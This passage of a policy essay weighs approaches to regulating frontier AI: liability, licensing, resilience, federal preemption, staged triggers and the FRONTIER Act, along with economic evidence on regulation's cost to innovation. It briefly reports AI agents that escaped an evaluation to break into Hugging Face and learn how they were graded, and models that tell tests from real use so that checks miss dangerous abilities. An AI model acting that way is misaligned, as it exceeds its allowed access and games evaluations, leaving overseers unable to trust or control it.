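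Some rules have sped up the adoption of a technology. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a 2000 law that made electronic signatures valid, which helped people trust online transactions, and to the 2016 federal rules for small drones, after which the numbers of registrations and certified pilots rose quickly. They reject the idea that society must choose between regulation and innovation.

### How far existing law reaches

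Supporters of restraint often say that AI is already regulated. Thierer cites laws against unfair and deceptive practices, civil rights law, product recall powers, and the common law, which judges develop case by case. Dickinson and Frazier explain how the common law would apply to AI. If a chatbot publishes a damaging falsehood about someone, a court can ask whether the company was at fault for releasing it, as it would with a newspaper. If a self-driving car crashes, the court asks whether the design was defective and whether anyone was careless. Lawsuits also bring out facts that no legislature could have foreseen. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, notes that judges adapted the law of civil wrongs to the internet without replacing it, and sees no reason why they can't do the same for AI.

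Holding AI companies liable has gained some unexpected supporters. A report in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai on the legal liability of OpenAI and Anthropic names three: the White House adviser David Sacks, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Khan wrote that current law has no exemption for AI.

But the courts have decided very little. The best-known case began in October 2024, when a Florida mother sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had talked for months with an AI companion, died by suicide. According to Observer's *A.I. Needs an Audit Trail. It Also Needs Someone to Own It* (2026), the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of an age check, but not for claims about the content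 it produced. The parties settled in January 2026 before any appeal, so the ruling set no precedent.

Liability is even harder to assign when AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, work in chains. In *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems*, Srinivasan (2026) imagines one company's agent passing a task to a second company's agent, which calls on a third company's. The combination, which no human chose, causes harm. Since January 2026, a California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it doesn't settle which of the three companies should pay.

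Daniel Gervais and John Nay, in a paper summarised in Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*, reply that courts have long assigned intentions to corporations, which have no minds, and can trace an AI system's conduct to people and firms in the same way. That answers the excuse that the machine acted by itself, but a victim still has to prove what each company's agent did, which requires somebody to have kept records. Srinivasan therefore wants a legal duty to make agents' interactions traceable. Existing law may thus need a new rule, made in advance, to work.

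Existing law also does not solve Shavell's problem of the company that cannot pay for a catastrophe. *Panel: AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel in Washington where one proposal was compulsory insurance modelled on the US law for nuclear accidents. This would leave the courts in charge of compensation, but the insurance requirement would also be a rule that applies before any harm.

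### Licences and the power of the state

A licensing system lets officials decide what a company may publish. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They developed this objection in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the degree that it restricts an activity before anyone has shown harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

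A voluntary test before release ranks low on this scale. Licensing ranks much higher, and advocates of restraint expect it to grow. Rivals can match a frontier model within months, and open-weight models follow soon after, so a licence for closed models would keep a dangerous ability scarce only briefly. To keep it scarce for longer, a government would have to restrict open-weight models as well, and might then try to control which research people can share.

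They cite the US government's attempts to control encryption software. It restricted exports, proposed guaranteeing itself access to private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption later made online banking possible. Their other precedent, a 1995 Senate bill, works partly against their slippery-slope argument. The bill would at first have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online, but legislators narrowed it, and the version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime.

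In the Washington Examiner's *America does not need a shadow approval system for AI* (2026), AI executive Aaron Poynton warns that voluntary review will quietly become an approval system. He expects lawyers to ask whether skipping review is risky, investors to treat review as a sign of responsibility, and agencies to prefer buying reviewed models. OpenAI's proposal to bar federal agencies from using unevaluated frontier systems would create this kind of pressure.

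Even without a licensing law, the US government can intervene, as it did in June 2026 when it made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models. By Narayanan and Kapoor's third test, such improvised action is worse than a statute that Congress has debated. A developer might be safer under a law that sent disputes to a judge within a fixed time than under an administration that had promised restraint but could change its mind.

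### Defending the target instead of controlling the model

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the most developed alternative to rules for frontier models. They call it resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. They start from the fact that a model often lacks the information to distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be selling shoes or trying to steal passwords, and the text could be the same. A model that refused every such request would be useless to honest people. A criminal can also split a harmful plan into steps that each look innocent.

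They conclude that the main defences must lie elsewhere. The defences against fraudulent email are filters, browsers that block malicious websites, and staff who know what to look for. Those against biological weapons include checks on orders for synthetic DNA and tighter control of dangerous materials. Such defences work whether or not the attacker used AI.

Supporters of regulatory restraint cite software testing as their favourite precedent. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers, partly because they had fuller access to their own systems. By contrast, they argue, limiting powerful AI to a few licensed companies would create a single point of failure. If thieves stole a model, or training became much cheaper, the limit would fail and society would have neglected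 its other defences. Concentration would also be dangerous because a flaw in one widely used model would expose all its users.

Nobody in this debate opposes stronger defences, and Anthropic proposes many of them. The disagreement is over whether these defences can replace controls on models. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge two difficulties with their approach. First, governments have been slow to build resilience because it requires money and cooperation from many agencies, while restricting a few companies is easier. Second, some of the measures they favour, such as releasing open models to promote competition, would make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one ever appeared. They consider that risk speculative enough to accept for now, while governments prepare to change course.

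Attackers can also adopt new technology faster than businesses do. A criminal can use a new model the day it comes out, while a school or a small hospital may take years to improve its security. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a temporary restriction could give defenders time to prepare. Supporters of testing before release want something similar, but they also want the power to block a release.

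### What the authors changed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. The incident posed a problem for the position in *AI as Normal Technology*, which had mostly defended regulating the use of AI rather than its development. OpenAI had not yet released the agents, so a rule on use might never have applied to them.

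Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, in their newsletter. They admit they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve at particular tasks such as hacking. They now consider it plausible that AI agents will shift the balance in cybersecurity towards attackers, and call for urgent action. They want lawmakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do, and want standards for how AI companies govern themselves.

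They keep one central claim, that dangerous behaviour will appear while AI agents are still clumsy and the damage is still small. The public reaction to the break-in fits this claim, because it was fierce although the harm was modest. Much of the case for restraint depends on the claim, since a policy of learning from harm works only if the first harms are survivable. A series of small failures is encouraging evidence, but it can't show that the next failure will also be small.

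### The campaign against state laws

Thierer uses these arguments to propose a "learning period", a temporary ban on certain new AI rules at federal, state and local level. It would give small companies room to experiment and officials time to find out which problems need a law. Existing law would still apply. He cites two precedents, a 1998 law against special taxes on internet access and a 2004 law that shielded private human spaceflight from federal regulators. Both began as temporary measures, but Congress made the first permanent in 2016 and has extended the second until 2028.

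In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz championed a proposal that would have stopped states from passing AI laws for ten years. The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1, according to FedScoop's *White House gives Congress its AI policy wishlist in new legislative framework*. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so in March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework with six aims: protecting children, safeguarding communities and small businesses, intellectual property, free speech, innovation, and preemption of state AI laws. Marar explains that the framework would still let states decide where data centres go and prosecute crimes that people commit with AI. He supports it but says it gives little detail, and he warns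 that Congress might never enact it in full.

Preemption is itself a federal intervention, because Congress stops elected state legislatures from acting. If no federal rule replaces theirs, the result is a decision not to regulate. Preemption is also hard to reconcile with the argument that legislators know too little. If nobody knows which rules work, letting several states try different ones is a way to find out. Thierer replies that the experiment fails when companies everywhere have to follow the strictest large state, and that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending in September 2025. But most bills never become law, and the three frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois are very similar in whom they cover. State rules probably conflict more for companies that sell AI for hiring or insurance, where legislators have defined even basic terms differently.

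Thierer himself would let CAISI oversee the safety of frontier models, with more authority and money if Congress chose, and is open to "light-touch" federal rules on transparency and liability. Dickinson and Frazier would accept narrow, temporary statutes for new dangers that the common law can't handle. Frazier would limit intervention to proven risks at the frontier. Amodei says the cyber risk is already proven, and the September essay comes close to the same view, so the dispute on cybersecurity is now less about whether to act than about whether the law should be able to stop a release. The two sides still disagree about what would count as proof of the risks from biological weapons and loss of control.

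## Regulating in stages

A government can act without settling that disagreement. It can make developers hand over information now, hire people who can assess it, and write stricter rules that take effect only after a trigger. A trigger is a capability, an event or an amount of computing power that the law specifies in advance. People who disagree about whether AI will ever help a novice make a biological weapon may still agree on what should happen if it does.

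This middle position differs from a permanent licensing system because the heaviest controls might never take effect. It differs from regulatory restraint because developers have some binding duties from the start and officials prepare the heavier rules before anyone has shown harm.

### Radical optionality

The fullest recent defence of the position comes from two legal researchers, Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*. They start from four premises:

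- There is a real possibility that within ten years developers will build "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to govern them.
- Because the systems would have military as well as civilian uses, governments will end up overseeing them in some form.
- Building the capacity to oversee them takes years.

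The case for preparing now depends mostly on the second and fourth premises together. If the risks were well understood, a government could write the final rules today, and if it could build a competent agency in a few weeks, it could safely wait. Winter and Bullock do not defend the first premise, and a reader who rejects it has less reason to accept the large spending they propose.

They use the example of nuclear technology to argue against regulatory restraint. They accept that excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that nuclear plants could have prevented. But hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. If AI turns out to have comparable military importance, they argue, a government that has made no preparations will probably respond late, harshly and incompetently, which would harm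 companies as well as the public.

They object to proactive regulation on the grounds that governments predict technology badly. In 1992, Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. They also reject the strict precautionary principle, and prefer a rule of thumb that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. That rule is a weak guide here because it describes the average technology, and the dispute is about whether frontier AI could be an exception.

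The strategy is "radical" because of how much its proponents would spend on it. They would fund a measure that had a 95% chance of being useless and a 5% chance of improving how the transition goes. The only downside they want governments to weigh carefully is harm to innovation. However, staff are limited as well as money. Few engineers can test frontier models, and an agency that assigns them to a useless project loses the work they could have done elsewhere.

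### What a government would do first

Most of the measures Winter and Bullock propose produce information. They distinguish transparency requirements, under which a company publishes facts about its models, from reporting requirements, under which it sends more sensitive facts to a government office. They estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed for the most advanced models would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Winter and Bullock would add independent audits once reporting works.

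Winter and Bullock also want to protect employees who report dangers. California's SB 53 gives special protection to staff whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risk, which leaves out most of a developer's employees. A law that covers only reports of illegal conduct would also be too narrow. Winter and Bullock point out that a company could probably have released a model like Anthropic's Mythos without warning anyone and without breaking any law, so an employee who raised the alarm would have had no violation to report. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover reports of "substantial and specific" dangers even when nobody has broken the law.

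The remaining measures would strengthen governments' own capacity. Governments would set security standards to protect model weights from theft, share test results with allies, and pay enough to recruit specialists. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding of CAISI, and Winter and Bullock consider even that far too little. They suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the US government could call on in an emergency.

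They would also let an agency decide which models count as frontier models, because a number written into a statute goes out of date. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier research and failed runs, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but the legislature would still have needed a new bill to change the threshold.

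One objection is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that reporting duties and better hiring are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They deliberately leave out wider emergency powers. They think the US government's dispute with Anthropic over a defence contract showed how an administration can turn such powers against a company for political reasons.

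This leaves a gap in the plan. A well-informed agency with no authority to act would have to ask Congress for a law in the middle of a crisis, and Winter and Bullock themselves stress that Congress passes few laws (27 in 2023). Conditional rules could fill the gap, but Winter and Bullock mention them only briefly, as one way to make regulation flexible.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, developed the idea of conditional rules in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published. An if-then commitment has the form "if a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place", and the developer must delay the model until they are ready. In his main example, the capability is guiding a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction.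 The developer would then have to ensure that users could not easily get this help and that thieves could not steal the model's weights.

Such a commitment requires little until the capability exists. Someone who thinks the danger is science fiction can agree to it, because they expect never to carry it out. Developers also learn from it which protections they will need, so they can start building them before the capability arrives.

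Karnofsky was writing mainly about companies' voluntary promises, though he thought they could later inform regulation. In a law, someone other than the developer would have to be able to check whether the condition has been met. Legislators would also have to decide whether the protections become compulsory automatically or only after an official imposes them.

### What waiting is worth

Economists worked out the general case for keeping options open in the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a wild area, for instance by damming a valley. A government that leaves the valley alone can still build the dam later, but it cannot restore the valley after flooding it. If people will later learn more about what the valley is worth, leaving it alone has an additional benefit, now known as quasi-option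 value. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), showing that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

Quasi-option value exists only if new information will arrive and can still change the decision. It can support either side of the AI debate, because it is a reason to delay both publishing a model's weights, which is irreversible, and passing a law, which is close to irreversible if nobody manages to repeal it.

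A calculation with illustrative numbers, which do not estimate any real risk, shows how these considerations interact. Suppose a rule costs society C = $10 billion. A technology has a probability p = 0.05 of causing a harm of L = $1,000 billion, and the rule would avert a share e = 0.5 of that harm. If the technology is dangerous, a government that waits has a probability q of getting a usable warning, meaning one early enough for the rule to work as well as it would have from the start.

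A government that acts now pays for the rule whatever happens, and society still suffers the harm that the rule fails to avert. The expected cost is

C + p(1 − e)L = 10 + 25 = 35.

A government that waits pays nothing if the technology is harmless. With probability pq the technology is dangerous and a warning comes, so the government adopts the rule and the total cost is C + (1 − e)L. With probability p(1 − q) no usable warning comes, and society suffers the full harm L. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

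pq[C + (1 − e)L] + p(1 − q)L.

Acting now is cheaper if the first expression is smaller than the second. Collecting the terms that contain C on one side and those that contain eL on the other gives

p(1 − q)eL > C(1 − pq).

The left side is the harm that an early rule would prevent but a late one would not. The right side is the expected saving from waiting, because a government that waits adopts the rule only if a warning comes. At q = 0.5, the left side is 12.5 and the right side is 9.75, so the government should act. At q = 0.8, the left side is 5 and the right side is 9.6, so it should wait.

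Suppose the government cannot repeal the rule, and that this adds a loss of 5 if the technology proves harmless. The chance that it is harmless is 0.95, so acting early adds an average loss of 4.75. At q = 0.5, the right side rises from 9.75 to 14.5, and waiting becomes the better choice. A government that waits avoids this added loss because it adopts the rule only after a genuine warning.

| Chance of a usable warning | Can the government repeal the rule? | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
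|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Yes | 35 | 37.75 | Act now |
| 0.8 | Yes | 35 | 30.4 | Wait |
| 0.5 | No | 39.75 | 37.75 | Wait |

The break-even warning probability is about 0.61 if the government can repeal the rule and about 0.42 if it cannot.

The example also shows how much preparation is worth. At q = 0.5, the government's best choice is to act now, at a cost of 35. If reporting duties and a competent agency raised q to 0.8, it could wait instead, at a cost of 30.4. It would be worth paying up to 4.6 for that improvement, nearly half the cost of the rule.

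The calculation does not resolve the disagreement over how likely a catastrophe is. At p = 0.005, waiting is better even if no warning will ever come. At p = 0.5 and q = 0.5, the government should act at once, by 125 to 7.5. Because estimates of the risk vary so widely, the formula is more useful for showing what people disagree about than for choosing a policy.

### Whether slow adoption helps people learn

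The example treats the chance of a warning as fixed, but it may depend on how widely people use the technology. Two economic models with different assumptions about this lead to nearly opposite conclusions.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that raises productivity in many industries but may turn out to be dangerous. If it does, some industries will be unable to go back to the old technology. Society learns about the danger over time, so the best policy in their model is to adopt the technology gradually, then faster as the evidence becomes more reassuring. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. Without regulation, businesses adopt too quickly because part of the damage falls on others. A single rule for every industry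 helps but is usually not enough, because industries differ in how much damage they could do.

Joshua Gans replied in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that the case for delay depends on how regulators learn about harms. If they learn mainly by watching people use AI, he argues, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals problems sooner and regulators can respond. The argument is stronger if people can stop using the technology once they find a problem.

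Which model fits better depends on the harm. Gans's assumptions fit well for software that screens job applicants, because an error may appear only after many employers have used it, and they can switch it off. The assumptions fit badly for an AI model that could help someone make a pathogen, because specialists can study that ability in a laboratory, and the first evidence from ordinary use might be an outbreak. Compulsory testing and reporting are useful in such cases because they let regulators learn without waiting for the public to use the AI model.

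### How much evidence to ask for

Researchers disagree about what "evidence-based policy" requires when evidence is scarce. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that AI policy should rest on scientific understanding instead of hype, and should also speed up the production of evidence. Governments could encourage developers to test models before release and disclose more about safety, monitor harms afterwards, and protect outside researchers from legal action when they look for flaws in good faith.

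Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, because harms that are hard to measure, or that only future systems could cause, will rarely meet it. They add that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, citing the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. With AI, the companies that would be regulated also hold much of the evidence. They therefore argue that the first aim of regulation should be to produce evidence, and list 15 goals for doing so.

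Both papers call for policies that bring out information companies now keep to themselves, so they agree on more than their titles suggest. Neither can establish how much evidence should be enough to justify a stricter rule. For example, if a test shows that a model gives novices some help with a dangerous laboratory procedure, officials may disagree about whether to act or order a larger study.

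The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks and possible remedies arrives slowly. Governments that act on limited information may adopt ineffective or harmful policies, while those that wait may leave society exposed. Staged regulation eases the dilemma at first, because collecting information is useful whichever way the evidence turns out. The dilemma returns when officials must decide whether to impose the heavier rules yet.

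### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have put part of this approach into law for a trial period. It was a 269-page discussion draft, which legislators publish for comment before introducing a bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have had to publish a safety plan and hire a licensed independent auditor every six months to check that they were following it. Developers would have faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

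The draft would have given CAISI a permanent legal basis. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that the draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre from fiscal year 2027 to 2029. An authorisation only permits the spending, so Congress would still have had to provide the money.

In return, states would have lost the power to regulate how developers build AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use them. Both this preemption and the transparency and audit duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Automatic expiry forces legislators to review a rule instead of leaving it in force by default. In the worked example, it reduces the cost of a rule that nobody repeals. If that cost fell from 5 to 2, acting early would again have the lower cost at q = 0.5, at 11.65 compared with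 12.5.

But an expiry date applies regardless of the evidence. If the risk had grown by 2029 and Congress was deadlocked, the federal duties would have lapsed just when the country needed them. States would have regained their powers at the same time, but some would have had to start again.

Opponents focused on the preemption. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the draft turned the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. They expected technology companies to use the freeze in court to attack other state laws. Part of the objection was that the freeze covered more than the federal duties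 offered in exchange. Those duties dealt mainly with catastrophic risk, but the freeze would also have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven bills containing most of the draft passed the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The new bill kept the basic design but changed most of the terms.

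| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July |
|---|---|---|
| Developers subject to audit | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years |
| Compliance audits | Every six months | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation per day | The same; $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order |
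| State laws displaced | Those on the development of AI models | Those that impose new duties on transparency, outside audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risk |
| Expiry | After three years, unless renewed | None in the official summary |

The official summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the July preemption clause as matched to the subjects that the federal law covers. This is close to Winter and Bullock's recommendation to displace state rules on a subject only when a federal rule on the same subject replaces them. But removing the expiry date would make a mistake harder to correct. The change is easy to miss. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that at a panel in December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia was still criticising a three-year preemption provision in the House bill, and called three years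 "a lifetime in AI".

After the November elections, Trahan published a new outline that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) calls this "floor preemption" and notes that it is unclear who would decide whether a state law is more protective. Floor preemption would let states keep experimenting but would remove much of what the industry wanted from the deal. A company could face audits under federal law and still have to follow stricter rules in California. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Any bill that Congress does not pass before the new members take their seats in January will have to start again.

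### How a trigger can fail

The value of staged regulation depends on q, the chance of a usable warning. A warning is usable only if somebody detects the danger, officials accept that the trigger has been reached, and the rule takes effect before the harm. Suppose the chances of these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Even though each is fairly high, their product, q, is only about 0.5. In the worked example, that is too low to justify waiting if the government can repeal the rule.

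**Missed triggers.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability before release. Compute thresholds can also miss dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them, according to the official summary. Raising them would exempt ordinary models as computing becomes cheaper, but it would not catch capable models that fall below the thresholds, the problem that DeepSeek illustrated.

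**Disputed triggers.** A capability is rarely just present or absent. The same international report notes that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help for novices trying to make biological weapons. Those models would have been covered by a rule that takes effect when the developer "cannot rule out" this ability, but not by one that takes effect when a model "has" it. The wording determines who has to prove what, so supporters of precaution and of permissionless innovation also disagree about how to define the trigger.

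The FRONTIER Act has a similar difficulty. Its emergency orders depend on an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as present or impending. The model would have to contribute materially to the harm, and helping with a weapon would count only if the help was not otherwise publicly available. A developer could contest each of these conditions. They protect companies from arbitrary orders, but stronger protection means the Secretary needs more evidence before acting.

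A trigger based on an accident takes effect only after the first harm, so it suits dangers that begin with small accidents. A trigger based on a test can work earlier, but only if the test takes place before the irreversible step. That step is publication for a model with open weights, but it might come during training or internal use for a model that could escape its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act therefore allows the Secretary to restrict development and internal use as well as release.

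Preparation can shorten the delay. If officials have already written the rule and trained staff to enforce it, the chance that it takes effect in time might rise from 0.7 to 0.95. In the example, q would then be about 0.68, which is high enough to justify waiting. This is the strongest practical argument for writing rules early, even if nobody wants to apply them yet.

A government can also set several triggers and act when any one of them is met. Two independent triggers that each work half the time would give a warning in 75% of cases. Real triggers are unlikely to be independent, though, because a developer that hides a bad test result may hide an incident too. More triggers also mean more false alarms. In the example, a government with a 75% chance of a warning could tolerate a false alarm in about one in three cases where the technology is harmless. If false alarms were more frequent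 than that, it would do better to adopt the rule without waiting for a trigger.

Someone also has to be willing to use the prepared rule. An automatic trigger reduces the influence of political pressure, but it also puts the rule into effect when officials have good reason to think the alarm is false. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce decide whether to act, even after an outside verifier has reported an imminent catastrophic risk.

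## What regulation does to innovation

A government deciding whether to act now or wait needs some idea of the losses a rule would cause. Fees for lawyers and auditors are easy to count. The loss of useful inventions that nobody makes because of the rule may be larger, but nobody can observe it directly. Economists therefore compare firms that a rule affects strongly with firms it affects less, or compare the same firms before and after the rule takes effect. Most of this research concerns privacy, labour and environmental law, because binding rules for frontier AI are recent.

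### Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to enforce in May 2018, governs how companies handle the personal data of people in the EU. It also applies to companies elsewhere that target European consumers. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever is larger.

The most familiar estimate of the GDPR's cost comes from a working paper, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, by Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022). For each industry in each country, they calculated the share of output that went to the EU in 2010. If the GDPR hurt companies, profits should have fallen more after 2018 in the industries that sold more to Europe. They estimated that exposed firms lost 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales.

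Two of the three researchers later published a revised version, *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024), with much weaker results. The original estimates of the GDPR's effect could have included the effects of other European troubles, such as Brexit. The revision adjusts for economic conditions in the EU, leaves out firms based there, and counts only sales to consumers, since the law protects individuals.

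| | Chen and colleagues | Frey and Presidente |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | About 698,000 firms in 61 countries (392,000 with complete data) | About 277,000 firms in 31 countries outside the EU |
| Average effect across industries | Profits down 8%, sales down 2% | None that is statistically significant |
| Effect on technology firms | Small firms' profits fell by almost twice the average; large firms saw little change | Profits down 2.1%, no significant change in sales |

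Even the 2.1% loss seems to have been temporary. It was no longer statistically significant from 2019, although there are only about half as much data for that year as for earlier years. One-off expenses rose but ordinary operating expenses did not, which is consistent with companies paying once for new computer systems. Smaller firms still did worse when the researchers measured size by employees or assets, but not when they measured it by sales, and the data include few small firms. Frey and Presidente do not claim that the GDPR caused the losses.

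Amazon, which has a commercial interest in simpler data rules, still cites the older figures on its European website. They also appear in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, a Brookings commentary by Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (April 2026).

### The missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) counted new products, a more direct measure of innovation than profits. It followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell nearly as steeply, so the missing apps would probably have included popular ones. Using an economic model, the researchers estimated that the lower rate of entry would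 eventually reduce consumer surplus, the value users get from apps beyond what they pay, by 32%.

The study has no control group, because the GDPR affected apps almost everywhere. In the year after it took effect, 42.1% of the apps from EU developers disappeared. In six distant countries, including India, Japan and Israel, the figure ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Janßen and colleagues think the law's influence reached well beyond Europe, but a cause other than the law could have produced similar numbers.

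Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) suggested that Google's own policies might explain why the Play Store lost so many apps around the time of the GDPR. In December 2017, Google announced new technical requirements for apps, and it then removed many that their developers had not updated. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and the total in its store barely changed that spring.

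This objection is strong against the figure for disappearing apps but weaker against the figure for new apps, because the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clean-up cannot explain. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already built. However, the decline in new apps began before the GDPR took effect. Developers may have been anticipating the law, or the market may already have been slowing. The estimate of a 32% loss to users depends on the assumption that the GDPR caused most of that decline.

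Johnson (2023) reviewed the wider literature in *Economic research on privacy regulation* and concluded that most studies, though not all, find harm to firms. He also found evidence of some improvements in privacy, a benefit that estimates of lost profits and missing apps leave out. Frey and Presidente found that technology companies took out more patents in fields related to the GDPR, so the law may have led to fewer new products and more new ways of protecting data.

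### Stopping at 49 employees

French labour law offers a cleaner test because many duties begin when a firm reaches 50 employees. At that size, a firm must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee, and appoint a union representative. Firms with 49 and 50 employees are otherwise much alike, so a sudden difference between them probably comes from the law.

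*The impact of regulation on innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below the 50-employee threshold. Growing demand in a firm's export markets normally leads to more patents, but firms just below the threshold responded much less than others, apparently because success would have pushed them over it.

Aghion and colleagues used a model of how firms invest and grow to estimate the effect on the whole economy. The rules acted like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduced innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The loss was almost entirely in small improvements, and the researchers found no fall in radical patents. A firm that expects to cross the threshold anyway has reason to aim for an invention big enough to justify the cost.

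The study measures the cost of the rules but not their benefits to workers. Its lesson for AI law is mainly about thresholds, because firms just outside the rules' scope changed their behaviour most.

### Rules that prompt invention

The business scholar Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995) that strict rules can make companies more competitive. Their claim, now known as the Porter hypothesis, is that well-designed environmental standards lead to inventions that partly, or even more than fully, offset the cost of compliance. Economists usually assume that a company would already have made any change that saves it money, but Porter and van der Linde replied that managers have limited time and information and overlook many such changes. When regulators made Dow Chemical close some of its wastewater ponds,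 for example, the company redesigned its process for $250,000 and saved $2.4 million a year.

Their evidence was mostly such cases, which cannot show how common these savings are. Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied to them in the same journal issue. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, the three economists compared $102 billion of US spending on pollution control in 1992 with estimated savings of less than $2 billion.

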